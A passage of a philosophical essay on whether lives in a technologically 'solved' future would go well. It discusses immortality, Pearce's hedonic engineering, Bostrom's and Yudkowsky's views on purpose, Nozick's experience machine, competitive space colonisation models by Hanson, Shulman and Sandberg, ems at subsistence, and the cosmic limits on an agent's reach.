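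The claim that a changing person loses what she wanted also seems too strong. A woman of seventy shares few interests with the girl she was at seven, but the girl had reason to want to grow up. Gradual change for reasons the person accepts seems different from waking up with a stranger's tastes. It is less clear whether a long series of changes, each acceptable on its own, is acceptable as a whole.

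Nobody has lived for centuries, so we can't settle the matter from experience. *Immortality and Meaning*, a 2009 paper on the Makropulos debate, concludes that neither side has firm grounds. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's argument, on which a few people with unusual psychology might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. How bad the bet is depends on whether it can be reversed, as EM could do by no longer taking the elixir. Fischer borrows Thomas Nagel's idea of choosing each Monday whether to live another week, and says that always choosing the week is equivalent to choosing to live forever. The two aren't quite equivalent, because the weekly chooser can change his mind.

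Memory loss is another way to avoid boredom. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes the suggestion that people could have the same categorical desires again if they forgot having satisfied them. In Eric Schwitzgebel's *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), two people watch ornamental carp and suppose that each lap of the pool surprises them. With a bad enough memory, a person could even meet a friend for the first time again and again. A hedonist can count every one of these meetings at full value, but anyone who thinks a shared past deepens friendship will count most of them as losses.

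### Pearce's proposal to raise the baseline

The philosopher David Pearce thinks utopians have neglected mood. He argued in *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk published on HedWeb, that wealth and long life would not make people much happier by themselves, because everyone's mood fluctuates around a partly inherited set-point. The lasting satisfaction of Swedish lottery winners suggests that he overstates this hedonic adaptation. But he is right that even a very rich society might contain people who are depressed for no external reason.

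Pearce considers three methods of raising mood: electrodes in the brain, drugs and genetic changes. Rats with electrodes in the right place press a lever for stimulation until they collapse. He objects to using electrodes in people because constant bliss would stop them from responding to their surroundings and leave them with no interest in raising children. He prefers genetic changes that would make everyone resemble today's *hyperthymic* people, who tend to be energetic and are nearly always very happy, but still respond sensibly to events. After such changes, someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference and enjoy both more.

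In an interview about this plan in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Raal, 2025), Pearce described present human moods as running from −10 to +10 and proposed a range from +70 to +100. People would still have better and worse moments, but the worst would be far better than anything anyone feels now. In a 2026 discussion on HedWeb, he compared this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout.

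The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a unit for measuring pleasure. Pearce says that +70 would be orders of magnitude richer than today's peaks, but on an ordinary scale it is seven times +10. A drop from +100 to +70 also may not protect people from harm as pain does. A man with his hand on a stove needs to move it at once, and he might not hurry if the burn felt wonderful. Pearce replies that behaviour depends on noticing differences in pleasure, not on its absolute level. That seems possible, but hyperthymic people are weak evidence for it, because they still feel pain when they burn themselves.

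Pearce also claims that pleasure produces meaning. He argues that depression drains life of meaning and intensely pleasant experiences feel intensely meaningful, so a superhappy world would be full of meaning. At most, this shows that happy people would *feel* that their lives had meaning, just as Bostrom's man with the altered brain may feel that grass gives his life meaning.

His best argument is a thought experiment about status quo bias. If we met aliens who had abolished suffering long ago, hardly anyone would urge them to bring it back. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), Bostrom uses a similar device in a footnote, where advanced visitors to Earth insist on preserving its ecosystem in its natural splendour, including its predators and psychopaths. Both examples are good evidence that people defend some evils only because they are used to them, but they don't show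 that everything people would miss is an evil.

### Bostrom's layers and Yudkowsky's fun theory

Bostrom answers the worry about redundancy in five layers, and people who reject one may still accept another. The first is pleasure. The second is the texture of experience. People could appreciate beauty or understand truths, and the content of these experiences might matter as well as how good they feel. The third is activity for its own sake, such as playing the piano because one likes playing, whether or not the music is useful.

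The fourth layer is *artificial purpose*. People can give themselves goals in order to have something to strive for, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole with a club. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and he thought that people in utopia would spend their time playing games. Once a golfer has the goal, he has real reasons to practise, but he may have had no reason to adopt the goal. Learning that other activities are pointless too will not persuade someone who finds golf pointless to take it up.

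The last layer is social and cultural ties, which I find the most convincing. If a woman wants her brother to cook for her birthday, a better dinner from a machine does not give her what she wants. Her brother therefore has a purpose that no technology can take over and that he did not have to invent. People can also have reasons to keep promises or continue a tradition in person. This reply may not work for every life, since someone without friends has fewer such purposes. Artificial friends designed to want that person's cooking would raise the same doubts as the adoration of Hiero's drugged subjects.

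Bayesian Investor notes that Bostrom is fairly cautious about endorsing specific features of a utopia. Eliezer Yudkowsky is less cautious, and wrote a series of posts on what he called *Fun Theory* in December 2008 and January 2009, condensing the advice into *31 Laws of Fun*. He mainly recommends replacing drudgery with better challenges rather than with ease, since making a video game easier does not always improve it. He also says people should keep encountering new things, and should grow more intelligent at a rate that lets them absorb their experience. Greater intelligence makes people bored sooner, because they generalise faster, but it also lets them take on challenges they couldn't have understood before.

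Some of Yudkowsky's laws count against Bostrom's artificial purposes. He thinks that a shortcut past a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse the shortcut. Under deep redundancy, every challenge would have such a shortcut. He also thinks that most people dislike being overshadowed, so vastly superior minds should not take part in the same activities. Chess suggests that this worry is exaggerated. A phone can beat the world champion, and people still play, mostly because they compare themselves with other people. But nobody has yet lived with machines that are superior in every field at once.

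Yudkowsky recommends changing the environment before changing minds, and preferring small mental changes to large ones. This is one of several laws he offers as advice to novelists and futurists. He has no experiments to support most of them, but this one seems sensible. A person who dislikes her new house can move back, but if she edits away the dislike, she will no longer want to. The problem is most serious when someone else does the editing, or when the edited mind no longer objects to a bad condition.

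### Changing one's mind and the experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes in her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely feel as if they did. If they are right to refuse, something besides experience matters to how well a life goes, and hedonism is false.

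People's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine might come from status quo bias. A woman who learned that she had been in the machine since birth, and that her real life would involve a stranger's body and no one she loves, might well stay. This weakens Nozick's argument without reversing it, since she could believe that she has missed something important and still find leaving too painful. In Raal's interview, Pearce says that entering the machine would be wrong while the world still has serious problems. Once people had done their duty, he would see no objection, and he would like to try it in his old age. He also argues that raising someone's hedonic set-point is different, because that person continues to deal with the real world.

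That is a fair reply about mood. A happier woman can still teach real students and know whether they have learned anything. It is less clear whether she can respond properly to bad news. If her friend dies and her mood drops from +95 to +72, she may cancel her plans and arrange the funeral, but she will feel better than anyone at a wedding today. Hedonists should welcome this, but someone who thinks grief is part of loving a person may want her to be able to feel it.

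Nozick also imagined a *transformation machine*, which could turn a person into whatever sort of person she wanted to be. She would really be brave or patient, so no one could object that she only seemed to be. His last device, a *result machine*, produced whatever results she wanted in the world. A post-instrumental society would have both. Nozick thought people would still object that machines were living their lives for them.

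His objection is strongest when people use machines for everything, and much weaker when they make a single change. A shy man who takes a drug to become less shy still has to make his own friends. If he removes his wish for friends instead, he may be satisfied, but he has shrunk his desires to fit what he can easily get. If he gives himself the false belief that his golf scores are saving lives, his situation is like being in an experience machine on a small scale.

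### An ordinary day, judged three ways

Yudkowsky advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has been getting used to it. Streets of gold and no more work sound wonderful to a tired peasant but might be less fun after two months. One such person might be Ines, who is 160 and designed bridges until machines did it better. Her mood stays between +70 and +100 on Pearce's scale.

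She wakes with clean teeth and a body that needs no exercise. In the morning she teaches her great-grandson to swim, and he swallows a lot of water. He could have the skill installed in a minute, but he asked her to teach him. After lunch she works on a geometry problem that a machine solved decades ago. She has told it not to show her the answer, and she gets about halfway. Then she argues with her brother over what their choir should sing. She considers having her irritation removed but calls him instead. In the evening she enters a simulation, which she believes is real while she is in it, and saves a village from a flood.

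A hedonist judges Ines's day by adding up how it felt. Suppose the lesson scored 85, the geometry 75, the quarrel 70 and the flood 98. That is a magnificent day by present standards, but by the hedonist's measure she would have done better to lie on the floor with an electrode holding her at 100. Pearce objected to electrodes on the grounds that people need to respond to their surroundings. In a solved world machines could do that for them, and in his 2007 talk he concedes that people might one day hand over everything unpleasant or mundane and enjoy uniform bliss. A hedonist therefore has little reason to prefer Ines's activities to the electrode, except as a way of producing pleasure or as a precaution in case the machines fail.

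On the desire-satisfaction theory, the swimming lesson went well because the boy learned from Ines, as they both wanted. Her geometry has not yet succeeded, because she hasn't solved the problem. The evening was partly a failure because she wanted to save villagers and there weren't any, but she also wanted excitement and got it. Suppose she had her love of geometry installed last year. If every desire counts, solving the problem will benefit her as much as if she had always loved geometry. If only the desires she would have if fully informed count, the theorist has to decide whether to use those she would have had before the change or those she would have after it.

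An objective-list theorist would probably value the lesson most, for the relationship. The geometry gives her understanding even though a machine worked it out first. It counts as an achievement if achievement means overcoming something difficult, but not if it requires contributing something new. The quarrel may also have value if she and her brother understand each other better afterwards. The flood adds little beyond practice at being brave. These judgements could be parochial. As Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* observes, people's answers about the meaning of life tend to describe what present-day humans enjoy. Ines could alter her mind to appreciate things we can't imagine, which a list written today might leave out.

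All three theorists can call this a good day, but Ines could easily have chosen one that only a hedonist would praise. She also wants some things that abundance cannot supply. Smith notes that only so many people can go to Oxford or Harvard. Similarly, for Ines's choir to be the best in the city, another choir has to lose, even if both get better voices.

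## Two civilisations competing to settle space

Ines can spend a morning teaching a boy to swim because no rival will take her city's resources while she does it. People who had to compete to survive might have to give up such mornings. If the groups that spend least on enjoyment grow fastest, people or machines with poor lives, or with no experiences at all, could end up controlling the future. Claim (b), that those who gain power will be capable of good lives and will spend resources on them, would then be false. Much of the debate is about settling space, because a race to do so could last billions of years.

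### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled a civilisation that spreads from star to star. He calls stars and other resource-rich places *oases*, and the craft that travel between them *seeds*. A seed lands, builds an economy from local materials and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. He also assumes that colonies act independently and that their values differ, or come to differ as they spread.

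Under these assumptions, the fastest colonists take over the frontier. Suppose two lineages leave the same star, and one holds concerts, which lower its average speed by 1%. When the faster lineage has travelled 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the other is 1,000 light years behind and finds the best stars occupied. The lineages that hold concerts disappear from the frontier, along with their values, even if nobody there dislikes concerts.

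In Hanson's model, frontier colonists trade growth for speed until they have no growth left to give up, which happens when an average of one seed per oasis survives to found a colony. Suppose each oasis launches 1,000 seeds and two survive. The number of frontier colonies would then double every generation. Some colonists could give up part of that growth for speed, by launching earlier or flying farther between stops, and their descendants would become the new frontier. In symbols, if an oasis launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, each colony has N/A successors, and the frontier is stable only when N/A = 1.

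Even colonists who fall behind use whatever they can reach to catch up, if they keep their ancestors' preferences. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, and he suggested that such colonists might have passed through our region long ago.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected on an email list that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that this would last long, but agreed that someone would have to build a model to find out. His paper also leaves out property rights and other cooperation among colonies. People often treat the argument as a forecast, though Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*,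 claimed only that a similar set of assumptions has at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

Physics also limits how much speed colonists can gain by launching fewer probes. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) supposes that a civilisation can convert matter into energy perfectly, makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The probes then travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. If 60% of the mass goes into probes, they reach 80% of light speed. If only 10% does, they reach 99.5%. Cutting the number of probes by five-sixths therefore makes them about a quarter faster, and further cuts can add no more than another half a per cent. A civilisation in a close race might still make these cuts.

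Sandberg adds that selection needs many generations to work. Hanson's seeds make many short hops, and faster colonists have a chance to pull ahead at each stop. Probes that flew directly from one galaxy to another would have far fewer generations, so competition would have less opportunity to shape their values.

### Bostrom on the loss of enjoyment

Hanson's colonists might at least enjoy competing, but in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition could remove enjoyment, and perhaps consciousness too. He described two ways this might happen to *uploads*, people whose minds run on computers.

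In the first, uploads buy mental skills as services. An upload that is slow at arithmetic pays for a program to do it, then does the same for planning and writing. Each purchase makes it more productive, and uploads that refuse lose business. Eventually, the successful enterprises are collections of specialised modules that no longer form a mind, and possibly none of them is conscious. The economy could then be far more advanced than ours and contain nobody who benefits from it.

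In the second, the uploads stay conscious but stop having fun. Bostrom suggests that humour, music and play evolved partly because they display intelligence and health in ways that are hard to fake. If employers and partners could inspect a mind directly, these displays would be useless, and minds that worked all the time would outcompete minds with hobbies. Even a small difference in growth could become decisive. Suppose one group earns 5% a year and reinvests all of it, while an equally rich group spends a tenth of its income on enjoyment and grows at 4.5%. After 1,000 years the first group is (1.05/1.045)^1000 ≈ 118 times as rich.

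This calculation assumes that each group can keep reinvesting at a constant rate for a thousand years. It also treats enjoyment as pure consumption, but pleasure helps motivate people and animals, so selection might preserve some of it. However, selection would preserve only as much pleasure as made those who felt it more productive, which might be much less than they would have chosen.

The loss of consciousness is more speculative. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares the structures that digital minds might lose to the feet of whales, which disappeared because they stopped being useful. But consciousness may not be a separate part that a mind can shed. Nobody knows whether being able to learn and plan as flexibly as a person is enough to make something conscious, but if it is, selection cannot remove consciousness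 and keep that ability.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that people who want good lives would lose almost nothing in a race for space. He imagines two civilisations that start to expand at about the same time, near each other, in unsettled space. The *Eudaimonians* (from the Greek word for flourishing) want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The *Locusts* only want to expand as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or negative welfare. Shulman thinks that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as the Locusts do until they reach the farthest available galaxies, and only then start to build good lives.

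Their one unavoidable handicap is that their probes must carry an instruction to do this. A probe that copies itself from local materials would already need an enormous amount of data for navigation, manufacturing and the program that runs it. Shulman guesses that the extra instruction would lengthen this data by one part in a billion. Data storage would itself be a small part of the probe. If it were a thousandth of the mass, the instruction would add one part in a trillion to the whole, and Shulman takes one in a trillion as the loss of speed. Over 10 billion light years the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

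10^10 × 10^−12 = 0.01 light years.

They would have travelled 9,999,999,999.99 light years when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion. At close to the speed of light, they would arrive less than four days late. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference. The instruction could be even shorter, since it might only tell the probes to obey further orders that travel behind the frontier.

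Shulman's result would fail in an endless universe that did not expand. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart. On the side away from the Locusts, the Eudaimonians have a lead of 10 light years and lose a trillionth of a light year for each light year they travel, so the Locusts overtake them after 10 ÷ 10^−12 = 10^13 light years. Beyond that distance the Locusts take everything. But in our universe distant galaxies are receding, and the farther ones recede faster, so a probe launched now could reach only those within some billions of light years. The race ends at the edge of this region, called the *affectable universe*, long before the Locusts could overtake the Eudaimonians.

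The outcome depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the Eudaimonians lost one part in a million instead of one in a trillion, the Locusts would overtake them after only 10 million light years and win nearly all the rest. With a starting distance of 10 light years, the Eudaimonians can tolerate a loss of about one part in a billion. Shulman's guess is a thousand times smaller, which is a comfortable margin if they really need to carry only an instruction.

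They also need the instruction to stay unchanged during the journey. Animals evolve because reproduction introduces errors, some of which help them reproduce. Computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the differences. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place. If a probe carries three copies and follows the majority, it will go wrong there only if at least two copies are wrong, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. More copies reduce it further. With almost no errors, selection has little variation to work on, and Hanson's assumption that values drift apart along the way no longer holds.

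Shulman's other main point is that the Eudaimonians would burn fewer resources as the race went on. Early in the race, each gain in speed can lead to many more colonies, so they would burn resources as readily as the Locusts, perhaps taking a solar system apart to build rockets. Late in the race there is little left to claim, so they would have no reason to burn the last places they reach. Those places contain much of what there is to win, because most of a sphere's volume lies near its surface. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the volume, and the outer half contains 87.5%.

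Shulman says that an even split of the affectable universe could be half as good as one in which the Eudaimonians had everything, which holds if the Locusts' half is worth nothing. Suppose a universe full of Eudaimonians is worth 100. An even split is worth 50 if the Locusts' half contains nobody, but 0 if it contains suffering as bad as the Eudaimonians' lives are good. In the second case, being able to compete with the Locusts is not enough, and the Eudaimonians would have to keep them from expanding.

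### Objections beneath the post

The first commenter on Shulman's post agreed that patient competitors could keep a large share of the unburnt resources, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. (Competition may also favour patient groups in general, because they save more.) Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. His answer deals with the temptation to burn resources along the way, but it doesn't help if the programmers describe a good life wrongly, since error correction would then preserve their mistake too.

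Hanson pointed Shulman to a passage in Hanson's own later work that partly supports Shulman. In it, Hanson argues that colonists could spend a tiny fraction of their resources on people who give up the race and stay at oases far behind the frontier, and still remain competitive for a long time. Those who stayed would have an advantage over later invaders, so their preferences would shape the region long after the frontier had moved on. Selection would hardly affect those preferences. Long-settled regions could therefore turn out good, bad or just strange, depending on what the early colonists happened to want.

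Another commenter worried that if attackers could seize settled star systems, everyone might have to devote all their resources to weapons, leaving none for good lives. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are very large. He granted that the need for defence could interfere with very slow plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. But the Eudaimonians could use their resources quickly instead. Sandberg gives another reason to expect few invasions. Defenders could destroy what they own rather than surrender it, so the invader would have used resources on the journey and gained nothing. That would deter an invader who wants resources, but not one who wants the defenders dead.

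The same commenter doubted that anyone would pay for probes built only to make strangers happy in distant galaxies. Shulman thought that Locust probes would be even harder to fund, since a launch would need a huge mobilisation and few people would find pure replication inspiring. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers scientific information, material from nearby stars and protection against alien colonists. He calculated that people could ship a mass equal to Jupiter's back across the galaxy over many millions of years, using only a moderate part of it as fuel.

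The commenter's most troubling suggestion was that the probes themselves might suffer. If running out of energy felt to a probe like starving to death, the voyage could contain a great deal of misery. Hanson's model makes this worse, because on its frontier all but one of the seeds from each oasis fail. Shulman answered that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, and that mines and factories don't do much computing either. He thought that even if the control programs had about the worst experiences possible, the good lives on the settled worlds would outweigh them, because those worlds would have far more computing power. The commenter largely accepted this answer, which compares total welfare but would not help any probes that suffered. Someone who thinks that happiness in one being cannot make up for agony in another would want to build probes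 that feel nothing, which may be possible.

Sandberg's work suggests a problem that the comments do not mention. He considers two groups that start from the same place and can see each other's plans. The richer group can send the same kind of probe to every destination a little faster and take everything, at least until both groups reach the highest speed their probes can survive. So if the Eudaimonians use a tenth of their resources for good lives at home before the launch, and the Locusts use none, the Eudaimonians may lose everything. To compete, they would have to postpone their enjoyment from the beginning, and the generation that built the probes would see none of the benefit.

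### Free copying and subsistence wages

Competition could also make lives poor without anyone leaving Earth. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described an economy of *ems*, his name for uploads made by scanning human brains. Ems would be cheap to copy. Suppose an em accountant costs $1 an hour to run and earns $50 an hour. Whoever pays for another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until the growing supply of accountants lowers the wage to nearly the $1 it costs to run one.

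Ems could return to subsistence even if most of them refused to be copied. Suppose that only one of 1,000 accountants agrees to be copied, and that its copies double every week. After ten weeks there are 1,024 of them. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi also says that a return to subsistence among digital minds may not need broad agreement.

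Before the industrial revolution, most people lived near subsistence because population grew about as fast as production. Production has since grown faster, so people are richer. Hanson calls the current period the *dreamtime* and expects it to end. Assadi finds one argument for this persuasive. The laws of nature are fixed, so there is probably a best way to grow food or perform a calculation, and technology will improve more slowly as people approach it. If population keeps growing, incomes will eventually fall. He is less sure that human birth rates would cause such growth, because researchers dispute whether the descendants of today's most fertile groups will keep having large families. If minds can be copied, the argument doesn't depend on birth rates.

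A subsistence wage would make workers poor, but someone who owned the computers would collect rent from billions of ems and could live as well as Ines. Free copying is therefore a weaker threat to claim (b) than the race for space, unless owners also have to compete by giving up their pleasures. It is a more direct threat to claim (d), that others will share in the benefit.

Hanson denies that poor lives must be bad. An em at subsistence can afford the computer time it needs, and it doesn't go hungry or fall ill. Pleasant virtual surroundings would add little to the cost. Most people in history have been poor, and saying that most of their lives were not worth living would be a strong claim. Similarly, Hanson says the colonists on his frontier, whose lives are as hard as those of wild animals, "can still find value, nobility, and happiness" because they have never known anything else.

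This is a good reply to anyone who infers misery directly from low wages. But the ems' acceptance of their lives would be even weaker evidence of a good life than the satisfaction people report in surveys. Assadi expects that whoever exists after a long competition will probably think the world is reasonable, since most systems work better when the people in them approve. Ems that resented their work would be copied less, so competition would produce contented ems whatever their lives were like.

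Competition also favours productive ems regardless of what motivates them. Assadi lists more joy in work and more fear of underperforming among the traits that might make digital minds better at their jobs. These two futures might be equally productive, but a hedonist would judge them in opposite ways. Animals evolved to feel both pleasure and pain, which suggests that neither motive always works better than the other. On the desire-satisfaction theory, an em that wants only to work does well either way, unless it wants to be rid of its fear. For an objective-list theorist, how well the em's life goes would also depend on whether it has time for friends.

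### Whether anyone will choose the future

All these arguments suppose that competition could produce a world its participants did not want. Assadi calls this an *evolutionary future*, in which competition between actors moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen beforehand. A world would still count if it turned out well or if its inhabitants came to like it.

Assadi's historical example is farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. He leaves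 open whether people today should regret the result, since farming also made possible wealth and medicine they would be unwilling to give up.

Assadi admits that modern societies keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suspects these practices survive partly because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate them. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to do so.

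He describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. If it is inevitable without at least one of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who put these at 60%, 50% and 50% would have to accept at least a 15% chance. Someone who gave all three the same probability would need it to be under about 22% to get below 1%. Assadi gives no numbers of his own. He wants to show that people who dismiss the possibility need to be very confident about something. His formula supports this only if a future without any of the three conditions couldn't turn out as people wanted by luck, and he says only that it is hard to see how it could.

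Shulman's argument is an example of the third condition. The Eudaimonians do not need to control the Locusts if each side can hold what it has claimed. But distance protects the Eudaimonians only once they have spread out. Uploads that compete for the same customers on the same planet have no such protection, so Bostrom's argument may still apply to them. These uploads could also postpone their enjoyment, but they would need a reason to expect the competition to end.

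Cooperation can work on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They enforced the system themselves, and they could watch each other because they fished on the same coast. But if a colony 1,000 light years away broke an agreement, nobody at home would find out for at least a thousand years.

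This is the main argument for a singleton. Bostrom concluded in his 2004 paper that only a singleton could control evolution over the long term. It could tax the most ruthless competitors, subsidise those who spend on good lives, and prevent anyone from escaping the rules. A smaller coalition that did this would fall behind outsiders. Hanson explains that while the home system is still growing and inventing, it can send richer and better-equipped forces to overtake colonists who break the rules. Once its progress slows, it can no longer catch a fast colonist with a good head start, so its threats no longer deter such colonists. A singleton that formed after that point would govern only the places it could still reach.

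Assadi adds that a world government would make choice possible but would not ensure that anyone chose well. It would also have to last. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did so for a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. A singleton stable enough not to break up could make its mistakes permanent.

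## An agent whose goal covers the whole universe

Suppose one agent wins the race for space, or never had a rival, and controls everything it can reach. It makes no technical mistakes and nobody can threaten it. Whether it gets what it wants still depends on how much it wants. Claim (c), that what controllers want lies within their reach, is easy to believe of someone who wants a quiet garden, but it is false of an agent that wants every galaxy arranged in a certain way, because most galaxies are physically out of reach. Still, missing most of what it wants may not make the agent's life bad.

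### Rousseau and the Stoics on wanting too much

In *Emile*, his 1762 treatise on education, Rousseau argues that people are miserable because their desires are out of proportion to their powers, and that anyone whose powers equalled his desires would be perfectly happy. By this standard, an insect with more strength than it needs is stronger than a conqueror who needs more strength than he has.

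More power does not help if desires grow faster, and Rousseau thought they usually do, because people can always imagine more than they can do. He mentions princes who are miserable over losing lands they never saw, and merchants in Paris who lament a misfortune in the Indies. He also describes a healthy, cheerful man who opens a letter, turns pale and collapses. Nothing has touched his body, and he would still be happy if the letter had gone astray. Rousseau thought that people who care about the whole world can be hurt by events anywhere in it. An agent that cared about every galaxy would be vulnerable to events in far more places than any prince.

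Rousseau's remedy is for people to want about as much as they can do. He denies that wanting less is enough, because someone whose desires were smaller than his powers would leave some of his abilities idle and would not enjoy his whole being.

The Stoics gave stricter advice. Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy in the Roman Empire, separated what is up to us, such as our judgements and choices, from what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputation. Nothing can thwart a person who wants only what is up to her. Cicero reports that the Stoics compared such a person to an archer whose aim is to do everything he can to shoot straight. Even if a gust of wind carries the arrow off target, he has shot well.

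An agent that wanted the universe to go well could follow this advice by wanting only to do its best, and it could then succeed completely without ever getting beyond one planet. But it is odd to care about trying and not about the result. A doctor whose only aim is to treat her patient correctly loses nothing if he dies despite correct treatment, and most patients would prefer a doctor who wants them to live. The Stoics allowed her to prefer that he live, but they protected her from grief only by making her happiness independent of his survival, which was the purpose of the treatment.

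Rousseau's balance avoids this difficulty, since it lets desires grow as powers grow. His argument for it is weaker, because he assumes that every unmet desire hurts. An astronomer may enjoy spending forty years wondering what is inside a black hole, even without finding out. An artificial agent might pursue goals without feeling anything. A hedonist should therefore worry about the gap between desires and powers only when it causes suffering. On the desire-satisfaction theory, the gap matters even if nobody feels it. For an agent whose goal covers the whole universe, physics limits how small this gap can be.

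### How much of the universe an agent can reach

Light has been travelling for 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang, but space has expanded as it travelled, so the most distant regions whose early state we can observe are now 46.4 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares the observable universe, which extends to those regions, with the affectable universe, which has a radius of only 16.5 billion light years. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, even light sent today will never reach a galaxy that is now beyond that distance.

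Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe makes up

(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045

of the observable universe, or about 4.5%. By Ord's estimates that is roughly 18 billion galaxies out of 400 billion.

The affectable universe is also shrinking. Its radius falls by about one light year each year, which puts an average of three galaxies out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of the total. In 50 million years, 1% of what is now reachable will be out of reach, rising to about 20% in a billion years and about 80% in 10 billion. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group will be left. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what a civilisation does in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion.

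Speed matters more. Ships that travel at half the speed of light reach half as far as light could and so cover an eighth of the volume, about 0.6% of the observable universe. At a tenth of light speed, they cover a thousandth of the volume.

Control also weakens with distance. A ship that goes more than about 8.2 billion light years from home can never return, and neither can any signal it sends. Seven eighths of the affectable universe lies beyond that distance. A ruler on Earth could settle those galaxies but could never find out whether the settlers had obeyed, and would have to send any correction without knowing what had gone wrong. Even neighbouring groups of galaxies will lose touch after about 150 billion years, although Ord thinks they could first exchange hundreds of messages and replies. An agent that wants distant galaxies to stay as it arranged them has to build ships and settlers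 that keep its aims without supervision.

Other civilisations may reach parts of the universe before our descendants do. Any that now exist within 33 billion light years of Earth could reach some of the same places. In 2021 Robin Hanson and three colleagues published a model in which expanding civilisations already hold a large part of the universe, and our descendants might meet one within roughly two billion years. The model depends on contestable assumptions about how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. If the model is even roughly right, the 4.5% figure is much too high.

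Some ambitious goals don't require an agent to spread so far, such as finding the answer to one enormous calculation. Computers in distant galaxies would have to send their results while the universe is still fairly warm, when the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is higher. Ord suggests that a single galaxy, by waiting about 500 billion years for colder conditions, might do as much computing as a billion galaxies whose results had to be sent earlier. He offers this as an upper bound, since nobody knows whether hardware could work at such temperatures.

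### One galaxy or all of them

Suppose two agents each control the whole affectable universe, in separate histories. Agent A wants one galaxy arranged its way, perhaps as a garden. Agent B wants every galaxy in the observable universe arranged like that. A stops after arranging its one galaxy, while B goes on to arrange all 18 billion it can reach.

A does better by the share of its goal achieved, at 100% against B's 4.5%, but B does 18 billion times as well by the amount achieved. B's share would fall to 1.8% if its goal covered everything that will ever be visible from Earth, a sphere with a radius of 62.9 billion light years. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) reports an estimate that the whole universe is, with 99% confidence, at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. If so, B would achieve at most 0.6% of a goal that covered all of it.

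Counting desires separately gives another result. Suppose B has 400 billion desires, one for each galaxy, of which 18 billion are satisfied and 382 billion are frustrated. If a frustrated desire is as bad as a satisfied one is good, B's total is 18 − 382 = −364 billion, while A's is +1, so B would have an appalling life. If B instead wants all the galaxies or nothing, as someone might want a complete set of stamps, it has achieved nothing. The galaxies are the same in all these cases, and only the structure of B's desires and the way of counting them differ.

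Each way of counting has absurd consequences. An agent that measures its life by the share of its goals achieved can improve it by ceasing to care about whatever it cannot have. An agent using the other measure can improve its life without limit by wanting things that are already true, such as that each star should be hot. Subtracting frustrated desires causes a similar problem. Most people wish that the slave trade had never happened, and no amount of power can grant that wish. If unfulfilled wishes lowered welfare in proportion to the size of what people wished for, caring about history would be enough to make anyone's life bad.

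A desire theorist might reply that such wishes don't count, because people can't aim at what they know is impossible. On this view, once B learns from cosmology which galaxies it can reach, its real aim is to arrange those, and it has succeeded completely. This seems right about what B plans to do, but less right about what it cares about. A mother who has tried every treatment for her dying son has carried out all her plans, but nobody would say that she got what she wanted.

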